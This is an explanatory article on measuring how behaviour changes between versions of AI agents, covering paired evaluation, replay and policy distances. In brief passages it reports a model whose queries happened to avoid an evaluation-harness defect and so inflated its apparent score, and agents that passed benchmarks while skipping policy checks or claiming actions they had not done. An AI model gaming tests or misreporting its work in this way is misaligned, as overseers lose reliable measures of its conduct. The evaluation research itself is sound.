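# Measuring how behaviour differs between successive versions of a learned agent

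## Agents, versions and the comparison of their behaviour

A learned agent is a program that acts step by step in an environment and chooses its actions based on training rather than rules written by a programmer. One example is the controller of a simulated robot trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Another is a customer-service assistant that runs on a large language model, looks up orders and issues refunds. Developers often replace such agents with new versions by training them further, switching to a newer language model, rewriting the instructions or adding a tool. They then check the new version's success rate on a set of test tasks. That rate can stay the same even when the new version does the tasks quite differently. To measure the difference in behaviour, developers can run both versions on the same tasks, or score both on the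 same recorded histories, and compute a number from what each does.

Developers want a measure of how much an agent's behaviour has changed before they release an update. Companies that build on somebody else's model want one whenever the provider changes that model, which can happen without notice. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) describes an illustrative firm whose agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has silently updated the model. Customer complaints would reveal a drop that large, but they might not reveal a change in how the agent reaches the same 93%. For researchers, a training run is also a long series of versions. In *Agent Spaces*, Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021) define a learning algorithm as a procedure that tries out a set of candidate agents, observes them and generates the next set, and they look for a way to describe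 how the candidates differ without using reward.

### What makes a version

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness* (many papers write "scaffold"), the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and manages its history. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" always means evaluating the harness and model together. An *agent version* is therefore one fixed combination of model, prompt, tools and harness, including settings such as the sampling temperature. Changing any of these makes a new version, even if the model's weights stay the same.

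The reason lies in how an agent arrives at an action. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to the end. Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of observations and actions,

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T),$$

and the *history* $h_t$ before the action at step $t$ consists of the task and everything in the trajectory up to the observation $o_t$. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ after each history $h$. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, who compare language-model agents in this notation, put the harness inside the policy. The model does not receive $h$ directly. The harness first turns $h$ into an input $C(h)$, by a rule that may keep only the last four steps, retrieve older ones that look relevant or replace them with a summary, and the model then produces an action from that input. Two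 harnesses with different rules $C$ give the same model different text after the same history, and so they will usually define different policies.

Reinforcement learning has a simpler example of this. Raisbeck and colleagues describe an agent as a neural network between an input function, which encodes the history as numbers, and an output function, which turns the network's numbers into an action. The same network makes two different agents if it is paired with two different output functions, such as one that always takes the action with the highest number and one that samples an action from the network's probabilities.

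Anthropic met this problem in the spring of 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces user complaints to three changes, all outside the model's weights. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a routine that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the routine clear it again on every later turn, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, but in a broader set of evaluations run later, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 dropped by 3% on one evaluation. Counting the reversals, a user of Opus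 4.6 on default settings went through at least six changes of agent version in under seven weeks, while the model stayed the same.

Changing the harness can change an agent's behaviour considerably. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) sorts the tool calls in 143,209 trajectories of coding agents into types such as search, reading, editing and testing. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its recognised file edits with a dedicated editing tool under a generic harness, and 92% under Claude Code. For file reads, the shares were 5.5% and 90.5%. Part of this shift follows from the tools that each harness offers, but it still matters to anyone who supervises the agent, because a monitor that watches only the editing tool would catch nearly all of the recognised edits in the Claude Code version and little more than a third in the generic version.

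### Performance, behaviour and whether a change is bad

Suppose a customer-service agent has four actions: look up the order (L), check the refund policy (P), issue the refund (R) and message the customer (M). A customer asks for a refund on an order that qualifies. The old version does L P R M, while the new version does L R P M. Both versions refund the right amount to the right person and send the same message. Both episodes count as successes, even though the new version issues the refund before checking the policy.

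Common scoring methods would give these two episodes the same mark. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. Reading a policy does not change the database, so the result is the same no matter when, or whether, the agent reads it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with much the same tools as the refund agent and edited correct runs so that they skipped the eligibility check. On full-price refunds, the amount and the reply matched the correct run exactly. On orders with a restocking fee, the same omission led to an overpayment, so success on full-price orders was weak evidence of success on the others.

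When comparing two versions of an agent, it helps to ask separately whether performance changed, whether behaviour changed, and whether the change was bad. Any combination of answers to the first two questions is possible.

| | Success rate the same | Success rate different |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour the same** | Both versions do L P R M, and the grader passes both | Both versions do L P R M, but the second test ran with a stricter grader |
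| **Behaviour different** | The old version does L P R M and the new one L R P M; the grader passes both | The old version does L P R M; the new one does L P M, and the customer gets no refund |

The cell at the top right differs from the others, and the mathematics explains why. Fujikawa and colleagues write the probability that an agent produces a trajectory $\tau$ on a task $x$ as

$$P(\tau) = w(x)\, p_0(o_0 \mid x) \prod_{t<T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

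where $w$ is the probability of the task, $p_0$ that of the first observation and $E$ that of the environment's response. Only $\pi$ belongs to the agent. The success rate is an average over this distribution, $\sum_\tau P(\tau)\, g(\tau)$, with $g(\tau) = 1$ if the grader passes the trajectory and 0 if it does not. Two versions with the same policy therefore have the same success rate, as long as tasks, environment and grader stay fixed. The converse fails, because a great many different distributions share the same average. So when the score moves and the behaviour seems not to have moved, the explanation is a change in the test, luck in a small number of episodes, or a record too coarse to show the difference, such as a log that contains R but not the amount.

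A change in behaviour can also interact with a fault in the test. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation harness. Much of the model's apparent improvement disappeared once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect.

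Cases in the lower left cell, with equal scores and different conduct, are easy to find. Fujikawa and colleagues ran eleven models on one household task in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, and all succeeded, some by a short route and some by longer ones. Badertdinov and Golubev searched for such cases systematically, taking all 60 pairs of configurations in their data that shared a harness, differed in model and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 common tasks. They compared each pair on six measures of workflow, including the number of actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code and the number of test runs. They counted a pair as differing on a measure if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three.

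Behaviour varies from run to run even when one version repeats the same task. To measure this variation, Badertdinov and Golubev also split each configuration's episodes into halves and compared the halves. Only 0.8% of those comparisons differed on three or more measures, but 31% differed on at least one, so a difference on a single measure is weak evidence that two agents behave differently. The pairs of agents they compared were different models, not necessarily successive releases of one model. Two agents that solved the same number of tasks may have solved different ones, but in selected cases large differences remained on tasks that both solved in all five attempts.

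Deciding whether a change was bad requires a standard, which neither a score nor a distance provides. Here the standard is the company's rule that the agent checks the policy before it pays. L R P M breaks this rule. On an order that does not qualify, it would also lose money, and the episode would become a negative flip, a task that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the new version had done P L R M instead, it would also have swapped two neighbouring actions, but it would have followed the rule and nobody would have had reason to object.

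In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tried to count the successes that fail a standard of this sort. They had GPT-5 judge *τ-bench* episodes from three models on criteria such as whether the agent complied with the policy, described it correctly to the customer and had done what it claimed. Between 27% and 78% of the episodes that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one criterion. These figures are rough, because GPT-5 can misjudge procedure and was also one of the three models tested.

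Not every such violation is serious. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) examines an airline episode from the successor to *τ-bench* in which the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned full reward. The paper's tool flagged four phrases, four messages that combined text with a tool call, and the agent's failure to look the reservations up again afterwards. An airline might well accept all of these. Scores can also be too low. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on the same benchmark because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer, though the airline might disagree.

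### What a distance must satisfy

A *behavioural distance* is a number for how differently two versions act, as opposed to how differently they score. Its inputs may be two trajectories, two policies or two whole distributions of trajectories. Mathematicians reserve the word *metric* for a function $d$ that assigns a non-negative number to every pair of objects and meets three conditions:

1. $d(x, y) = 0$ if and only if $x$ and $y$ are the same object.
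2. $d(x, y) = d(y, x)$, which is symmetry.
3. $d(x, z) \le d(x, y) + d(y, z)$, which is the triangle inequality.

The first condition means that a distance of zero shows that nothing changed. Symmetry means that the distance is the same whichever version is called the old one. With the triangle inequality, a team with a long series of releases can add up the distances between each release and the next to get an upper limit on the distance between the first release and the latest.

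A *pseudometric* satisfies symmetry, the triangle inequality and $d(x, x) = 0$, but it allows $d(x, y) = 0$ for some $x$ and $y$ that differ. Raisbeck and colleagues give the simple example of comparing two agents by their actions in one chosen state. Agents that act alike in that state are at distance zero, even if they act differently everywhere else. The absolute difference between two success rates is also a pseudometric, since it assigns distance zero to any two versions that succeed equally often. Any metric on action counts likewise becomes a pseudometric when applied to trajectories. For example, the trajectories L P R M and L R P M are at distance zero because each contains the same four actions once.

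A comparison is sometimes meant to treat different objects as the same. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) uses a pseudometric, which allows a distance of zero between different objects. Different reward functions can lead to the same optimal policies, and the paper treats such functions as equivalent. Raisbeck and colleagues treat two networks as the same agent if they compute the same function with different parameters, or if their behaviour differs only after histories that occur with probability zero. For an agent that calls tools, a random request number in each call is an obvious difference to ignore. However, when a measure ignores some differences, a distance of zero no longer shows that two objects are identical. Developers therefore have to decide before measuring which differences they can ignore, because later statistical analysis cannot recover them.

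Some useful measures of behavioural difference are not even pseudometrics. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) averages the difference between two policies' action probabilities over the states that one of them visits. Swapping the policies changes the states used in the average, so the result can change, and the triangle inequality can also fail. Raisbeck and colleagues call a closely related measure "a sort of backseat-driver metric", because it describes how one agent would have acted along a path that another agent took. Such a measure is useful to a developer who wants to know what the new version would have done in the states the old version visited, but the upper limit on drift over a series of releases does not hold for it.

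## Matching the episodes

A developer comparing two versions must first decide which episodes to compare. If the old version handled Monday's customers and the new one handles Tuesday's, a difference in the versions' tool calls may come from the customers. Matching the episodes removes such causes. Developers can match episodes by task, by task and environment seed, or by a whole recorded history.

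### Same task, same seed, same history

The loosest way to match episodes is to give both versions the same task. For example, both refund agents get a customer with the same order and request. This requires only a fixed list of tasks, and it removes differences in task difficulty. Random events in the environment can still differ, such as the wording of a simulated customer's replies or a time-out in the payment system.

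Episodes match more closely when the versions are also tested with the same *environment seed*, the number from which a simulator generates its random events. *TANDEM* (2026), which compares ways of training several agents together, tests every trained policy on the same 100 simulated worlds, with seeds 201 to 300. A separate seed controls the randomness of training. Developers can match episodes this closely only if they can seed and reset the environment, which they cannot do with live websites or human customers.

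The closest match gives both versions the same recorded history $h_t$ and compares only the next action. The developer replays a trajectory from the old version and gets the new version's choice of action at each step. The environment doesn't have to run, so the developer can replay real customers' records without accidentally issuing refunds. However, the new version never has to respond to the results of its own actions.

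### Why pairing helps

Let $A$ and $B$ be the results of the old and the new version on one task. A result can be success, written as 1 or 0, or a measure of behaviour such as the number of tool calls. Squaring the deviation of $A - B$ from its mean and taking the average gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance is positive if tasks with a high result for one version tend to have a high result for the other too. It is zero if the developer draws a separate set of tasks for each version. Over $n$ tasks, the variance of the average difference is $\mathrm{Var}(A-B)/n$.

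Suppose the old refund agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and the new one on 76%. The variances are $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ and $0.76 \times 0.24 = 0.1824$. With a separate set of 200 tasks for each version, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.3424/200}$, or 4.1 percentage points, so the 4-point drop could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both versions face the same 200 tasks and disagree on 12, with ten that only the old version gets right (negative flips) and two that only the new version gets right. The covariance is 0.142, and subtracting twice that from the summed variances leaves 0.0584, for a standard error of 1.7 points. The same drop is now 2.3 standard errors from zero. Getting this precision from separate sets would take nearly 1,200 tasks per version.

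On real benchmarks, pairing gives smaller gains when the models are less alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a test of 164 programming problems on which a model scores about 50%. The gap between two models must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem as well reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the remaining noise comes from variation in each model's answers to the same problem. Some of the same questions are probably hard even for unrelated models, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain from pairing "free".

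Pairing on the seed follows the same logic. Both versions run under the same random events, so bad luck affects both and cancels in the difference. Statisticians call this the method of *common random numbers*. If the two versions' results have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, then $\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, paired runs therefore estimate the difference as precisely as ten times as many independent runs.

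Correlations that high do occur. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained the tax policy of a simulated government with and without a basic income, using 22 shared seeds. Across three training objectives, the correlation between results with and without the basic income ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one objective, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while treating the runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The seed controlled the training as well as the test, so these figures need not carry over to comparisons of two agents that are already trained. Pairing increases the noise if seeds that favour one version tend to hurt the other, because the covariance is then negative.

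### When a shared seed stops matching

A random number generator started from a given seed produces a fixed sequence of numbers, which it returns in order. Suppose a simulator draws one number for every tool call and lets the call time out if the number is below 0.05. The sequence begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.81. The old version does L P R M, so its policy check (P) gets the second number and times out, and its refund (R) goes through. The new version does L R P M, so its refund gets the second number and times out. The refund therefore fails for only one version, even though both episodes used the same seed.

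*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) analyses this fault in epidemic simulations. In its example, the program draws one random number to decide whether person 1 catches a disease and, if so, a second for the incubation time. The third number then decides whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program never draws an incubation time, and person 2 gets the second number instead. Person 2 may therefore fall ill in one run and not in the other, although nothing about person 2 has changed. Averages over many seeds remain correct because each run is still a valid simulation, but the misalignment makes comparisons of single episodes meaningless and can wipe out the gain in precision.

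One remedy is to give each kind of event its own sequence of random numbers. *Contextual Chain* (2026) did this in a simulation of computers that exchange updates after a network failure. Before this change, policies that scheduled more exchanges used up more numbers and so met different outside events. The numbers can still shift within each kind of event, however. Buffalo and colleagues instead compute each number from the seed and a label for the event, so earlier draws don't affect it. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) eliminated the misalignment in three health simulations and, in some applications, needed less than a tenth as many runs.

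The developer's choice of labels affects the comparison. With the label "first refund call", the refunds of both versions succeed or fail together, which suits a fault in the payment system. With the label "second tool call", the old version's policy check and the new version's refund succeed or fail together, which suits a network failure at a particular moment.

### How small differences compound

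Even when random events are perfectly aligned, two versions share a history only until their first different action. If they choose differently with probability $q$ at each step, independently of earlier steps, then a fraction $(1-q)^T$ of $T$-step episodes stay identical. For $q = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, this is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. On average, the versions act identically for the first 31 steps. The other 19 steps come at or after the first difference, although the versions disagree on only 2% of decisions when given the same history. With $q = 0.002$, about 90% of episodes stay identical.

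Treating disagreements as independent is a simplification, since in practice they may cluster on particular tasks. If the versions never disagree on half the tasks and disagree at 4% of steps on the other half, the average is still 2%, but 56% of the episodes stay identical. A first difference also doesn't always have lasting effects. For example, the sequences L P R M and L R P M leave the same entries in the database.

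Compounding also limits how much common random numbers help. *DC-Ada* (2026), which tests small changes to the sensor processing of robot teams, expects a positive covariance when the change is small and the trajectories remain similar. Once two episodes diverge, they may share few further random events.

### Replay against live runs

Replay prevents compounding by returning the new version to the recorded path before every decision. On the old trajectory L P R M, the developer compares the two versions at the start, after L, after L P and after L P R. Suppose they differ only after L, where the new version would issue the refund instead of checking the policy. The developer now knows which decision changed, but not what would happen next, because the recording contains no history that begins L R. The new version might check the policy late (L R P M) or never (L R M).

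A live run would settle that question, but it makes the cause harder to find. L P R M and L R P M differ at two positions, both because of one changed decision. In a long episode, dozens of later differences may come from a single change. Some evaluations therefore use both methods. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) scores a controller for tool-using agents at stored decision points and then runs it on whole tasks, because the stored points cannot show how repeated interventions change the later trajectory.

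Results on recorded histories can predict live results poorly. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a test of six checkpoints of a robot policy in which accuracy at reproducing recorded actions had an average correlation of 0.31 with success on the real robot, while success in a visually matched simulator had a correlation of 0.92. For driving policies, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found an even weaker link between offline error and simulated driving than earlier studies had reported. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *GUI-Libra* (2026) attributes the gap to two causes: the agent reaches states that the recording lacks, and a state may allow several valid actions when the recording contains only one.

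The first cause applies fully to a behavioural distance, but the second matters less, since a different valid action is still a different action. The effect of the first depends on how far the new version strays from the recording, and *Physical AI* also cites offline estimates that improve when the recorded and tested policies are similar. It describes one offline score whose ranking of 15 models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from real trials. Recorded histories may therefore work well for a minor update but badly for a change of model. Fujikawa and colleagues, who score agents on shared recordings, likewise derive an error bound with a mismatch term that grows with episode length.

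### The replay gap

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a recording goes out of date when the model changes mid-episode. The study concerns routers, programs that choose a language model for each step of an agent's work to save money. Developers often test routers by stitching together recorded outputs of different models, as though switching models would not change the rest of the episode.

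The experiment used a simple coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, with a limit of 50 steps. The two models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Gonuguntla let one model finish a task, chose points 30% and 70% of the way through, and rebuilt the environment at each point by rerunning the recorded actions. The rebuilt environment matched the recording exactly in 707 of 708 branches. From each point, the other model continued in a live branch and the same model continued in a control branch. Six rounds of 30 tasks produced about 900 runs.

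The table gives two results for the part of the episode after the fork. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. The share still valid is the proportion of recorded steps before the first command that differs.

| Switch | Fork | Edit distance, same model | Edit distance, other model | Share still valid, same model | Share still valid, other model |
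|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, 92% to 97% of the remaining recorded steps came from situations that the live branch never reached. About three quarters of early switches changed the next command, compared with 35% of same-model branches for the small model and 6% for the large one. Because the small model's reruns already varied a great deal, the switches from large to small give the clearest estimate. In that direction, an early switch added 0.66 to the edit distance (95% interval 0.58 to 0.74).

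There is much less evidence on outcomes, because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks. Five switched branches, on three tasks, ended with a different outcome from the original run, while none of the 359 control branches did. Gonuguntla also predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own recorded run on the same task. In the five cases where the prediction or the live branch was a success, the prediction was wrong every time, whereas always predicting failure would have been right in two.

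The two models differed in size and ran in different numerical formats, so the gap between them may be wider than between two successive releases. The fork is useful beyond this study because it isolates a decision, as replay does, and the live continuation then shows what follows from it.

*Importance sampling* is a statistical correction for replay that gives each recorded trajectory a weight. For each step, it divides the new version's probability of the recorded action by the old version's, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight. Over 50 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of 117, and a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.005, so a few trajectories can dominate the average. Gonuguntla adds that a language model can write an unlimited number of different actions, and the old version may have almost no chance of producing the ones the new version prefers.

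### The direction of the comparison

Replay along the old version's trajectories yields the distance

$$D_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}} \sum_t d\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid h_t),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big),$$

a one-sided average of the kind described earlier. Even with a symmetric $d$, it can differ from $D_{\text{new}}$, the average over the new version's histories. Take $d$ to be the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two versions' action probabilities.

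Suppose that after L the old version checks the policy with probability 0.9 and issues the refund with probability 0.1, while the new version has these probabilities reversed. The distance at this step is 0.8. After L P, both versions issue the refund, so the distance is 0. After L R, the old version always checks the policy and the new one always messages the customer, so the distance is 1. If they agree everywhere else, then $D_{\text{old}} = 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$ and $D_{\text{new}} = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.7$. The old version seldom issues the refund first, so its records contain few of the histories in which the new version skips the check.

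Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric value of 1.3, but the triangle inequality can still fail. Raisbeck and colleagues accept that distance depends on a path and define a family of distances $d_a$, one from the perspective of each agent $a$. If a team keeps one reference agent for all its releases, every comparison uses the same histories, so symmetry and the triangle inequality both hold. However, the team learns nothing about differences in places the reference agent never visits.

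### Independent or shared noise

When two versions run live, the average distance between their trajectories also depends on how their random choices are related. A *coupling* is a rule for drawing two random results together without changing the probabilities of either one. Suppose the old refund agent checks the policy first with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.8. If they draw independently, they differ in $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 26\%$ of pairs. Two independent runs of the old version differ in 18% of pairs, so most of the 26% would occur without any update. If both versions instead use the same random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the old one checks when $u < 0.9$ and the new one when $u < 0.8$, they differ in 10% of pairs. Two copies of the old version that share $u$ never differ.

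The effect grows with the length of the episode. Over ten such decisions, 95% of independent pairs of episodes from the old and new versions differ somewhere, as do 86% of independent pairs of episodes from the old version alone. Under shared noise, the figures are 65% and zero. The average distance between trajectories therefore depends on the coupling, and a developer who reports it has to state the coupling too. The difference in the average number of policy checks is the same under either coupling.

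No coupling can make two choices agree with probability greater than one minus the total variation distance between their distributions. Reaching that limit in general requires knowing both distributions, but *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) analyses a method that comes close without either version knowing the other's distribution. Both versions share a random number $u_i$ for each possible action $i$, and each picks the action with the smallest value of $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$, where $p_i$ is its own probability for that action. If one version chooses evenly between two actions and the other chooses evenly among those two and a third, they agree two thirds of the time, which is the maximum possible, compared with one third for independent draws.

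In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) applied this sampling to whole answers from language models. Shared noise cut the number of samples needed to estimate a difference in accuracy by up to 75% for similar models, but had essentially no effect for very different ones. When a judge model compared answers drawn independently, a Llama model and its compressed 8-bit copy tied for first place, but with shared noise the original ranked first alone.

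The method needs the models' token probabilities and a common vocabulary, so it suits fine-tuned or compressed versions of one model better than a switch to another provider. In an agent, its benefit also fades as the episode goes on, because each shared number is tied to a position in the text. If one version adds a single extra word, all its later words are paired with different numbers.

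## Comparing choices at the same state

Once two versions face the same history, a developer needs to measure how differently they choose. The distance between the versions' weights, the parameters that training adjusts, is an unreliable measure of this difference, although it is the easiest to get because it requires no episodes. Behaviour can stay the same after a large change in the weights or change after a very small one.

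### Weights and behaviour

Take a small network that scores one action from a single input $x$ by the formula

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, 3x) + 5\max(0, -x).$$

For example, a network might have two hidden units, $\max(0,3x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and four weights, $(3, -1, 2, 5)$, with the incoming weights listed first. Swapping the hidden units along with their outgoing weights gives $(-1, 3, 5, 2)$. The straight-line distance between the two lists is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1, but every score stays the same because the swap only reorders two terms in a sum. A layer of 256 hidden units can be ordered in $256!$ ways, all of which give the same policy.

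Suppose a network gives the policy check a score of 1.000 and the refund a score of 0.999. An update that adds 0.002 to the refund's score reverses the ranking, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action switches from always choosing the policy check to always choosing the refund. If the agent instead samples actions in proportion to the exponential of their scores, its probability of issuing the refund only rises from 49.975% to 50.025%.

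For this reason, researchers usually compare behaviour by comparing policies' outputs. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) measure how varied a team of simulated robots is by comparing the action distributions that the robots' policies produce from the same observation. They reject parameter differences as a measure of this variety.

### Distances between two action distributions

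Suppose a customer returns an item that cost €60, and the company charges a €10 restocking fee. The refund agent pays either €50, which is correct, or €60. The old version pays €50 with probability 0.9. The table compares it with three possible new versions.

| New version's probability of paying €50 | Most likely action | Total variation | KL, old to new | KL, new to old | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
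| 0.8 | same | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.044 | €1 |
| 1.0 | same | 0.1 | infinite | 0.105 | €1 |
| 0.4 | different | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.751 | €5 |

The *disagreement rate* is the share of states in which two versions choose different actions. Developers can compute it without probabilities, even for a model whose provider returns only text. If the versions sample their actions, developers can compare each version's most likely action, which would differ only for the version in the bottom row. If they compare sampled actions instead, the rate depends on how the two versions' random choices are coupled.

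The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, from a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

For the top row, the KL divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037$ nats, where a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit. The logarithm of $p(a)/q(a)$ measures how strongly the action $a$ favours $p$ over $q$ as its source. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over actions from the old version, so it measures how much evidence one such action gives, on average, that the new version did not produce it. It is infinite in the middle row because a single €60 refund would rule out the new version as the source.

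The KL divergence is not a metric, because it depends on the direction of comparison and fails the triangle inequality. If three successive releases pay €50 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the divergences between neighbouring releases are 0.037 and 0.026, but the divergence from the oldest release to the newest is 0.116, nearly twice their sum. Adding up the divergences between releases would therefore underestimate the total drift. Averaging the two directions makes the measure symmetric, but it still fails the triangle inequality, as Bettini and colleagues point out about an earlier diversity measure for learning agents with discrete actions.

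The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest total movement of probability between actions that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement is the amount moved times the distance it travels. In the top row, a probability of 0.1 moves from €50 to €60, so the distance is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ euro. If the wrong refund were €500 instead of €60, the distance would be €45, but the disagreement rate, total variation and KL divergence would not change.

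The Wasserstein distance suits agents with numerical actions, such as motor commands, because it reflects the size of a difference. Suppose two versions of a controller draw a steering command from normal distributions whose means are 0.1 apart, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The KL divergence is $0.1^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.5 nats for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 nats for $\sigma = 0.01$. Bettini and colleagues use a variant of the Wasserstein distance that averages squared distances and takes the square root, which gives 0.1 in both cases. They chose it because trained policies often concentrate on their mean action, and the KL divergence between policies with different means grows without limit as they do so. Tool calls such as checking a policy and sending a message have no obvious distance between them, so the developer has to invent one. Setting every distance between different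 actions to 1 makes the ordinary Wasserstein distance equal to total variation.

### Which states to average over

Each of these distances applies to one state, so a comparison of two versions needs an average over many. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, include the distribution of states in their definition of a policy distance,

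$$d(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s)}\big[D(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s), \pi_2(\cdot \mid s))\big],$$

alongside the per-state distance $D$. Changing $p$ produces a different measure even if $D$ stays the same. Suppose the old and new refund agents act differently only on orders that do not qualify for a refund, and there they always disagree. If such orders make up 2% of real requests and 40% of the test suite, the disagreement rate is 0.02 on real requests and 0.4 on the tests. Both figures are correct, but a developer who wants to know how many customers the update will affect needs the first, and one who is looking for policy violations may learn more from the second.

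Bettini and colleagues collect observations by running the policies, because they cannot evaluate an integral over every possible observation. They criticise an earlier method because it compares agents on randomly sampled states, including some the agents had never encountered in training. Behaviour in such states may be arbitrary and may never matter in use. The comparison also suffers if the average includes too few of the states that decide the outcome.

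Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in gridworlds, small mazes made of cells. They compared policies at three levels, averaging over all states: the probabilities of actions, the resulting movements between states, and the resulting reward. In a maze called Doorway, the distance between action probabilities could fail to show that two policies led to different movements and outcomes. Giving more weight to the decisive cells might fix this, but a developer can't tell from action probabilities alone which cells are decisive. In another maze, the reward-based distance did not reflect that two policies took different routes. The movement-based distance separated the policies in every maze, but for most software agents, measuring it would require running the environment.

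### From single steps to whole trajectories

For the KL divergence, there is a choice of histories that makes the per-step comparison exact for whole episodes. The formula given earlier for the probability of a trajectory multiplies the agent's action probabilities by factors for the task, the first observation and the environment's responses. Both versions face the same tasks and the same environment, so dividing the old version's probability by the new one's cancels those factors and leaves

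$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)}{P_{\text{new}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t<T} \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The average of the left side over the old version's trajectories is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions. On the right side, fix a history $h_t$ and average over the action that the old version takes next. The result is the KL divergence between the two versions' action distributions at $h_t$. Averaging over histories and adding up the steps then gives the *chain rule*,

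$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}} \sum_{t<T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big).$$

After L, the earlier pair of refund agents check the policy with probability 0.9 (old) and 0.1 (new), and otherwise issue the refund. The divergence at this step is 1.76 nats. After L R, the old version always checks the policy. If the new version now does so with probability 0.01, the divergence there is $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats. The old version reaches L R in only a tenth of its episodes, so this step adds 0.46 nats. If the versions agree everywhere else, the trajectory divergence is 2.22 nats. The trajectory divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the new version sometimes messages the customer straight after L R and the old version never does.

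The chain rule averages the divergence at each step over the old version's histories, so a developer with enough recorded trajectories and both versions' log-probabilities can estimate $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{old}} \| P_{\text{new}})$ without live runs of the new version. Averaging the log-ratios of the recorded actions is enough, so the developer does not need a list of all possible actions. Replay usually doesn't show what the new version would do in a live run, and estimating the reverse divergence requires such runs.

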